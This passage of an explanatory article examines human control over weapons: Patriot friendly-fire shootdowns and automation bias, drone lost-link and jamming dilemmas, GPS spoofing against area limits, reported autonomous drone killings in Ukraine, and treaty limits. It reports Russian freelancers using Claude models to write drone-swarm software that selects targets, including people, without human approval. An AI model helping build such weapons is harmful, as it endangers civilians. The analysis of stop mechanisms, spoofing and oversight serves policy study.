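| Understand | 55 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Command | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Take effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **65** | **40** | **16** | **16** |
| Time available | About 60 | About 60 | About 5 | About 25, if the missile flies for 20 |
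| Condition met? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For the Tornado, the time for understanding includes 20 seconds to read the flight data, plus either 35 seconds to get an answer from headquarters through the neighbouring battery or 10 seconds over a direct link. The crew lacked the communications equipment for a direct link, which on these figures would have left them with 20 seconds to spare instead of 5 seconds too few. They might also have managed without headquarters by waiting for the aircraft's path to change.

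In the F/A-18 shootdown, nobody could realistically have stopped the launch in the few seconds after the order. The crew needed to check the track before the order, while the launchers were still on standby. This arrangement was dangerous because standby was the only barrier to firing, and the order that removed it sounded like preparation.

### A stop that a crew would use

The last column of the table suggests that the crew could have stopped the missile after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. The crews believed they had fired at a real ballistic missile, and their screens then showed that they had destroyed it.

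The timing condition therefore depends on how long the crew takes to notice a mistake, as well as on the speed of the equipment. If nothing on the display suggests a mistake, noticing it may take longer than any missile's flight, and even an abort button that works in one second will not help because the crew has no reason to press it.

Whether people use a stop also depends on what they expect and what they stand to lose. At another Patriot battery, about 100 miles (160 kilometres) further south, the second F/A-18 appeared first as an unknown target and then as an enemy missile. Riggs reports that the battery's officers received orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time than the battery near Karbala, whose crew believed the missile was about to hit them.

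The next day, the battery near Karbala saw 15 apparent missiles at once. It had lost contact with the battalion's command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders did not trust the system and held fire. The equipment was essentially the same as on the night of the shootdown. The episode shows that a crew could refuse to follow the display. It doesn't prove that the commanders had become better at recognising false tracks, because 15 simultaneous missiles may have looked less plausible than one.

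In a more recent case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication. Calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A ceasefire order takes only seconds to give, but it has no effect unless the people at the controls hear it and act on it.

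### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly considering evidence against it. Hawley identifies excessive trust in Patriot as a major cause of the shootdowns. This trust came partly from the system's apparent success in 1991 and partly from training that emphasised fixed drills over critical thinking. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, although the war in Iraq involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

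Monitoring is also difficult in itself. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of work. When a machine does most of a task, its operators lose track of the situation and take longer to step back in. Over months or years, they also lose skills they rarely practise. Simulators can help, but the unusual situations in which human judgement matters most are hard to simulate.

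Automation can increase the training that operators need, because they must understand both the battle and the software. After 1991, the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

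A crew might trust Patriot too much even if its software rarely made mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew the software correctly identified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights could easily overlook this.

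The real proportion of false alarms was probably much higher. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. If there were 200, more than 95 per cent of the missile warnings were false. Crews apparently ignored or rejected most of the false warnings, so human supervision was of some use. It failed when a warning looked especially convincing or the crew felt in immediate danger.

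*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk substantially, because Patriot's poor identification equipment left them with too little time and information. It puts more blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software, with too little early input from users. The argument about experience is stronger for the F/A-18, whose false track looked real to several batteries, than for the Tornado. The British board thought waiting would probably have been enough in the Tornado case, and a better-trained crew might have recognised that option. But experience alone would not have helped much if the doctrine was still to fire early.

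These accidents are not a reliable measure of automation bias. The data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 were not working, so investigators could not establish exactly what its crews checked or for how long. The accidents also have no comparison group. A controlled experiment could show the same tracks to two groups of operators, only one of which sees the software's classification, and compare their errors.

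### When waiting is more dangerous

The case for automatic fire is strongest in a saturation attack, when an enemy launches so many missiles that the defenders cannot check each one. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to check each track. The crew can check only six, and in semi-automatic mode it must either approve the other 14 unchecked or let them through. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He also warns of operators who trust the system too little and slow it down.

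Failing to intercept a missile can kill more people than shooting down an aircraft. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software, not a hesitant crew, prevented the interception of an Iraqi Scud, which hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers.

A simple model compares the two dangers. Let p be the probability that a missile warning is real and q the probability that waiting to check it would let a real missile through. Let M be the number of people the missile would kill and A the number who would die if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. If checking always reveals the truth, waiting costs pqM lives on average, while firing at once costs (1 − p)A. Waiting is better when

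pqM < (1 − p)A, or p < A / (A + qM).

Suppose the aircraft has a crew of two, the missile would kill 28 people, and waiting carries a 20 per cent risk of letting it through. The crew should then wait if the probability that the warning is real is below about 26 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous it is to wait:

| Chance that waiting lets a real missile through | Wait if the probability that the warning is real is below |
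|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 7% |

This helps to explain why a battery far behind the front could reasonably hold fire when a battery under apparent attack might not. But if only nine of 209 missile warnings were real, a typical warning had about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Even the battery under apparent attack should then have waited, unless its crew had good reason to think their warning was more reliable than most. They may have thought so, because the track looked more credible than earlier false ones and other batteries seemed to confirm it.

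In a saturation attack, most warnings are likely to be real and waiting is more dangerous, so under the same model, firing immediately is the better choice. One setting is therefore unlikely to suit a whole war. A commander could allow automatic fire during a confirmed mass attack and require human approval when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in 2003. Recognising a mass attack quickly enough to change modes is difficult, especially when a faulty system can display 15 false missiles at once.

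People also misidentify targets without automation. CNA reports that fratricide, meaning attacks on friendly forces, caused 19 of 109 American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. On 28 March, the pilots of two American A-10s saw orange markings on a convoy near Basra and asked whether friendly vehicles were nearby. A controller told them there were none. The pilots decided the markings were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

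More time does not necessarily prevent such errors. In Afghanistan in February 2010, the crew of an American drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and described them to troops on the ground as more threatening than the video analysts did. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. It recommends spreading human control across planning, information sharing and the choice of operating area instead of concentrating it on the final decision to fire.

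In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They were wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes removing people from decisions to kill in close combat on the ground, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air, where there is less clutter. The airspace over Iraq in 2003 is a counterexample, because it was crowded with friendly aircraft that Patriot could not reliably tell from missiles.

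### What changed after 2003

Immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force made the most drastic change by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested in an attack. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

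Other changes dealt with identification. The Army announced in 2004 that it had added satellite radio to battalion command centres to improve contact with headquarters, and had improved the software that classified aircraft and matched tracks from different sensors. After the British inquiry, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every type of IFF failure on the Tornado. Both measures address the IFF failure that probably occurred on the Tornado that was shot down, without its crew knowing. The Defense Science Board also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot operators.

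The Army also now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, using situations similar to those of 2003. But Hawley found that courses had not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

There is little public evidence that these changes solved the problem. Riggs's sources said false missile tracks still appeared in exercises after the war. More than a decade later, Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

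*Machine Failing* cites evidence that, before the war, operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training, so the crew that took the Tornado for a missile had not been warned that Patriot could make this mistake.

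## Drones that lose contact with their operators

A Patriot crew that noticed its mistake could send an abort command to its missile, but a drone operator can do the same only while the radio link works. Distance, hills, a broken antenna or an enemy jammer can cut the link, and the drone then follows its lost-link behaviour. According to *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, a student project at George Mason University, an aircraft in this condition "becomes autonomous until the link is re-established". If the link returns after two minutes, the operator can stop the drone, but it may already have attacked.

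### What a drone does when the signal stops

Designers have five basic choices, and each suits some situations better than others.

| Behaviour | When it works well | Main danger for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone knows its position and has a safe route home | It carries a live warhead back over its own side and may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Loiter | The interruption is short | It is easy to shoot down, and its battery runs out |
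| Land | The ground below is empty | The enemy captures it, or civilians find it |
| Neutralise itself | It is over the sea or empty land | An enemy can destroy it with a jammer |
| Continue the mission | An operator has already approved the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Manufacturers often combine several responses to a lost connection. According to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the company's X10 drone first tries to reconnect for a period set by the operator. Meanwhile, it hovers if a pilot was flying it manually, or continues if it was performing an automatic task. If it doesn't reconnect in time, it flies to a place chosen before take-off and lands. U.S. Air Force instructions for the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, similarly require crews to load a lost-link procedure before launch, including a point for holding or ditching the aircraft.

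*System Considerations*, a US Navy training text, requires every drone to have a means of automatic recovery if it loses its link, so that other air traffic can predict its movements. In war, this predictability also helps the enemy, who can wait along the drone's route home.

Military users may therefore want to turn the automatic response off. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual for a small winged drone, explains that loss of communication is expected when the drone's tactical version flies "stealth" missions. Operators can disable the trigger that would otherwise bring it home. But if they pause the drone in mid-air with the trigger disabled and then lose the link, it holds its position until contact returns or its battery runs low.

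### The jamming dilemma

Jamming creates the same dilemma for armed drones as for supply robots. If a drone stops when it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. If it keeps operating, its operator cannot stop it when it makes a mistake.

Suppose jammers cut the link between 40 drones and their operators. A drone that continues without the link hits the right target 70 per cent of the time and attacks something it should not 2 per cent of the time. If all 40 continue, they will make, on average, 28 more hits than if they stop, but also 0.8 wrong attacks that nobody can call off. Stopping them is better only if one wrong attack does more harm than 35 hits do good.

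The same weapon could reasonably have different lost-link settings depending on where it is used. A mistaken attack in a town may kill a family, while one along a front line that civilians have left may waste a drone on a burnt-out tank. Few commanders on such a front line would choose to have the drone abort its attack when it loses contact.

The calculation also leaves out how the enemy would respond. Once it learned that jammed drones abandoned their attacks, it would buy more jammers. If these cut 90 links instead of 40, only 10 drones could attack. But jamming may also disrupt navigation, so drones that continue may make more mistakes than they did in tests.

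A drone that loses the link could instead disable its weapon and fly home. This saves the drone and avoids an unsupervised attack, but the jammer has still protected the drone's target.

### When the programmed response fails

The software that controls a drone after it loses contact can itself be faulty. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, and that the helicopter should then have returned to base. Instead, it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into restricted airspace near Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the city. It flew unguided for more than half an hour, according to Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010), before operators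 regained control through another ground station.

The apparent cause, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), was a command that reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. Testers who checked commands and the lost-link routine separately would have missed the fault, because it appeared only when a command interrupted the routine. The Navy restricted flights and changed the software.

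A more dangerous failure had occurred a year earlier, on 13 September 2009, when the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission in Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked documents, adds that the drone was heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter destroyed its engine with a missile, but the operator then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside.

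The fighter served as an off-switch of last resort, which was possible because the Reaper was a large aircraft on a steady course through airspace that American fighters controlled. A swarm of small munitions over enemy territory could not be stopped this way.

The Air Force lost two smaller Predators in the same war that spring. One was carrying a Hellfire missile when it lost contact, failed to return and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Searchers never found the other. The lost-link software may not have been at fault in either case, since a breakdown that disables the radio, such as a power failure, may also leave an aircraft unable to fly home.

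### Why jamming led to on-board guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching live video. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor describes them as common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. A Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the strike rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent for most FPV units and could be as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. A jammer on a tank is especially effective because its signal is strongest during the drone's final approach, when the pilot most needs the video.

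On-board guidance avoids this problem. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer then tracks it through the camera and steers the drone into it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised success rates from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

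Those figures call for some caution because CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who benefit from good results. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a precise point. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises a Forbes article, reports mixed results from frontline commanders and concludes that human pilots were still better. But even a much smaller improvement would appeal to an army whose drones often miss without it.

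Russian developers also announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The light attack drone resists jamming and homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot about a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

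This kind of guidance removes the off-switch only briefly. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. A munition that searches for its own target without a link for 20 minutes is beyond its operator's control for more than 30 times as long. The shorter period still carries some risk, because if smoke hides the target, tracking software may switch to a nearby object without the pilot seeing it.

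CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian operators still made the decision to attack and could override the automatic functions. They could do so only while they had a link to the drone. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, those drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal.

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a Ukrainian test in which drones had no link to their operators even before any jamming. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. SOFX reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets with on-board AI and attacked without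 human approval.

The chosen area and the drones' batteries limited the attack, but apparently nothing limited the type of target. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by the technology site Tom's Hardware. The commander was relying on the area containing only enemy soldiers, because the drones might not have spared a civilian or prisoner there.

Apparently, nobody could have recalled the drones once the attack began. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that the drones cut their own communications link. If they had a link during the flight to the area, operators could have recalled them only then.

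The evidence for the test is thin because it comes from one man, a drone maker speaking at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in London. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Without video from the attacking drones, they could not establish exactly what each one had selected or whether some had attacked the wrong things. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal places the test around mid-2024, while SOFX links it to a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

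Kokhanovskyy's account is still plausible because the individual technologies existed, and a drone maker had little obvious reason to contradict the government's position that humans decide when to use lethal force. Ukrainian military officials were still stating that position in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). The test probably happened in some form, but the number of deaths and the drones' accuracy remain unverified.

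### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe nobody was steering it. It was flying with about five other drones, and none was transmitting. The drones, small winged craft called Molniyas, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each.

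Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted. According to Meduza, investigators found stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target it could recognise. The Insider reports that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

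These limits were tighter than those reported near Bakhmut. The operators had chosen one site, and the software looked for a certain type of object. But the site was in a city, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that civilians were sheltering near the explosion. The precise boundary did not protect them because the operators had drawn it around a place where people were likely to be.

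The drone had no antenna to receive orders, so nobody could have recalled it. Because it operated without a communications link, it did not need lost-link behaviour.

The evidence for Russian responsibility is strong because investigators had wreckage of a known Russian type, but the evidence that the drone selected its own target is weaker. It had no antenna, so nobody could steer it, but a drone that flies a stored route to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either. The best evidence for autonomous targeting is the code, and public descriptions of it come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, each with an Nvidia computer, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

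It is also unclear whether target selection caused the deaths. If the drone exploded because it could not avoid a building, the immediate fault was in its navigation, and a less advanced drone might have hit the same building. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence supports that description better than the claim that an AI chose to kill three people.

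Two months later the AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Russian developers had used its Claude models to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic describes the developers as probably freelancers, not a state body. They designed the system to select targets, including a category labelled "person", and to detonate without human approval. Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on circuit boards, but none in combat.

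Anthropic's account does not connect this project with the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The freelancers began it in mid-May 2026, and Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones over the city that month. The freelancers' drones were also meant to coordinate as a swarm, whereas those in Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting.

However, the design appears to lack the separation between the AI and the abort function that the Pentagon's safety guide recommends, because a small language model on each drone was to control attacking, observing and returning to base.

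Meduza quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, as saying that Ukrainian forces are also testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### How often a remote stop works

A remote stop works only if several things go right in succession. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the link works when the drone makes a mistake. If it does, there is an 80 per cent chance that the operator notices, and if the operator sends the order, a 99 per cent chance that the drone obeys. The chance that the stop works is

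0.60 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.475, or about 48 per cent.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its drone obeys 99 per cent of stop orders, even though operators would fail to stop more than half of the drone's mistakes. The table shows which improvements help most.

| Situation | Link works | Operator notices | Drone obeys | Stop works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 99% | 48% |
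| Drone always obeys | 60% | 80% | 100% | 48% |
| Better-trained operator | 60% | 95% | 99% | 56% |
| More reliable link | 95% | 80% | 99% | 75% |
| Link works, but the video is poor | 60% | 50% | 99% | 30% |

The result cannot exceed the lowest figure in the chain, so with a 60 per cent link, more training or better software cannot raise it above 60 per cent. Sending the order again helps if a brief burst of interference caused the first failure, but not if a jammer is still running. The figures also apply only if the operator has time to react, which the Patriot crews of 2003 often did not.

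A drone's link to its operator has two channels, one carrying video and data to the operator and the other carrying commands to the drone. Either can fail without the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes the missing Predator as having lost its return link, the channel from the aircraft to the ground.

Suppose the video works 75 per cent of the time and the command channel 80 per cent, independently, so that both work 60 per cent of the time. An operator who sends a stop order whenever the video disappears, without waiting to see a mistake, would stop

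0.80 × 0.99 × (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25) = 0.67, or 67 per cent

of the drone's mistakes instead of 48. But this rule would also stop about a fifth of the flights on which nothing was wrong, and an enemy could exploit it by jamming only the video.

### What time and area limits can replace

A drone can enforce limits on time and area without a link to its operator. These limits can replace a stop order that the operator would send because the drone had searched for too long or flown too far. They also allow a compromise in the jamming dilemma by letting the drone continue after it loses contact, for example for up to ten minutes and only inside a certain valley.

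A time limit gives a drone fewer chances to make a mistake. If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in each minute of searching, the chance of at least one such attack is 26 per cent over 30 minutes and just under 10 per cent over 10 minutes. An area limit can reduce the chance per minute by keeping the drone away from roads and villages.

Neither can replace an order that depends on new information, such as news that soldiers are surrendering or that a bus has driven into the valley. For a drone without a link, the commander must judge before launch how likely such changes are and choose a time limit short enough for that judgment to remain valid. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that once a drone is jammed, liability depends only on the inputs made before launch, and argues for a new treaty partly for that reason.

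The drone also needs a safe state for when its timer expires. Some of the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and came down largely intact, so the timer should disarm the warhead or send the drone somewhere people can recover it.

### How a false position defeats an area limit

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns out these signals, and the receiver can usually detect that they are missing. Spoofing replaces them with imitations timed to match a different location, so the receiver reports the wrong position without indicating an error.

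Suppose a drone may search only within 4 kilometres of the centre of a valley, and an enemy transmitter makes the drone's receiver report a position 10 kilometres west of the true one. When the receiver reports the centre of the valley, the drone is 10 kilometres east of it. The drone will search a circle of the right size in the wrong place, and the two circles do not overlap because their centres are more than 8 kilometres apart. The software has enforced the boundary correctly for the reported position, but the drone may be over a village or its own side's troops.

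A sudden jump of 10 kilometres in a drone's reported position is easy to detect, because no drone can move that fast. An enemy can instead shift the reported position gradually. At 5 metres a second, the error reaches 6 kilometres in 20 minutes, and the drone's computer could misclassify the shift as the effect of a moderate wind.

An enemy can also use spoofing to make the receiver falsely report that the drone has left its area. The drone may then turn back or disarm itself, which lets the enemy use the area limit as an off-switch. Designers face the same dilemma as with jamming, because a drone that ignores suspicious position reports may leave its area, while one that obeys them is easy to stop.

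A timer is harder to spoof because an ordinary quartz clock needs no outside signal, provided that designers do not let the satellite receiver correct it. Such a clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in 20 minutes. A timer also limits how far a drone can fly, but a drone travelling at 150 kilometres an hour can still cover 50 kilometres in 20 minutes. That limit may be tight enough over the open sea but is of little use in a valley 8 kilometres wide.

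A drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, but the sensors' errors grow over time. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A cautious designer could shrink the permitted circle as the uncertainty grows. The 4-kilometre circle would then have a radius of 2.2 kilometres after ten minutes and disappear after about 15, when the drone would have to stop searching.

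A drone can find its position without satellite signals, and without errors that grow over time, by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried such pictures to stay on course, and the same method could keep a drone inside a boundary. It would be less reliable over water, in fog or after fresh snow, so the drone would still need a timer for when it cannot recognise the ground.

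## Treaty limits, from self-deactivating mines to autonomous weapons

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already requires some weapons to carry a timer that works without an operator's signal, and it specifies how often the timer may fail. The CCW is a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. States revised Protocol II in 1996, and the new version took effect in December 1998. Its technical annex sets the limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance.

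### The numbers in the mine rule

No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup mechanism that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand working after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, unless they are in a marked, fenced and guarded area.

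Self-destruction means the mine blows itself up. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. The exhaustion has to be irreversible because a battery that stopped working in winter could recover in spring. American scatterable mines use both methods. A battery powers a clock and an electronic fuze, and the mine explodes when the clock reaches its setting, for example 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the clock fails, the battery eventually runs flat and the fuze can no longer fire, although the explosive remains.

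If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. If 1,000 remain, the backup must deactivate at least 990 of them, a failure rate of at most 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

The danger can be measured in mine-days. One mine-day is one working mine on the ground for one day. The table shows the most mine-days the annex allows over ten years.

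| Period | Working mines, at most | Mine-days |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Next 90 days | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Rest of the ten years | 10 | 35,300 |
| **Total** | | **425,300** |

Ten thousand ordinary mines that kept working for ten years would produce 36.5 million mine-days, about 86 times as many as the same number of mines that met the annex's limits. But 70 per cent of the compliant mines' mine-days fall in the first 30 days, when the annex allows every mine to be live. Each later mine-day may be more dangerous, because civilians tend to return once the fighting has moved on.

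### Tests and field experience

Under the zero-failure rule that missile ranges use, 29 successes in a row show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct. Showing directly that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days takes 2,995 successes in a row. A method that needs fewer mines is to disable the clocks on 299 and check that every battery runs flat in time, which shows that this backup fails at most 1 per cent of the time.

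As with the two strings of a flight termination system, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. But in a battery-powered mine, the most obvious shared cause of failure is harmless, because a battery that dies early stops the fuze as well as the clock.

Governments that keep such mines cite very low failure rates. In 2020 a Pentagon official put the chance of an American mine still being active after 30 days at six in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 500,000 tests without a failure, so the figure almost certainly depends partly on calculation.

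Experience in the field has been less reassuring. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 that had not exploded, or about 1.7 per cent of all the mines used. This is well within the annex's 10 per cent limit, but a failure rate of six in a million would have left only about one unexploded mine.

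The two figures measure different things. Some of the mines in Kuwait had probably deactivated, and others may never have armed, in which case the annex's percentages would not count them. But a clearance team can't tell a dead mine from a live one by looking at it, so it has to treat both as dangerous. A minefield of 10,000 mines could meet the rule exactly and still leave 1,000 unexploded mines to clear.

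### Why most states chose a ban

Many governments thought the 1996 rule too weak and negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW, which decides by consensus. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. About 160 states belong to it, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

The main objection to self-destructing mines was that a timer does not help a mine distinguish a soldier from a child. Supporters of a ban also argued that an exception would let rich armies keep their advanced mines while poorer ones had to give up their cheap ones. The 1996 protocol had already faced this problem and allowed states up to nine years to meet its technical limits. A total ban is also easier to police, since any anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal is a violation, however reliable its timer, except for a small number kept for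 training.

The argument continues. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Ottawa Convention in late 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. For a state that expects an invasion, mines that protect a border for two weeks and then destroy themselves are a serious alternative to having no mines.

### The proposed limits on autonomous weapons

The CCW is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that changed with each round of talks. Under the 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make autonomously. The weapon should stay within "a defined perimeter" and attack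 only military objects. It should also be unable to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning during flight, without human intervention.

The limit on the number of attacks is useful because software tends to repeat its mistakes. A drone with four missiles that mistakes one school bus for a missile launcher may well do the same with the next three, and a limit of one attack would keep it from firing on them. The US directive's rule on ending engagements does not explicitly include such a limit.

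Under the December draft, states should ensure either that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner" or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. A munition with a 20-minute timer and no radio would therefore comply, even though nobody could stop it after launch.

Unlike the mine annex, the draft sets no numerical limits. It does not define "timely", and a state could set a duration of 20 minutes or 20 days. Most of these provisions also use "should" rather than the mine annex's "shall".

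### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty with stricter limits. Its position paper, ICRC (2026), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and their targets, duration, scale and area of operation would be limited. They would also need effective human supervision and timely deactivation "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". This wording seems to treat the automatic mechanism as a fallback, while the December draft treats it as an equal alternative.

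ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording borrowed almost unchanged from the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could be used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering.

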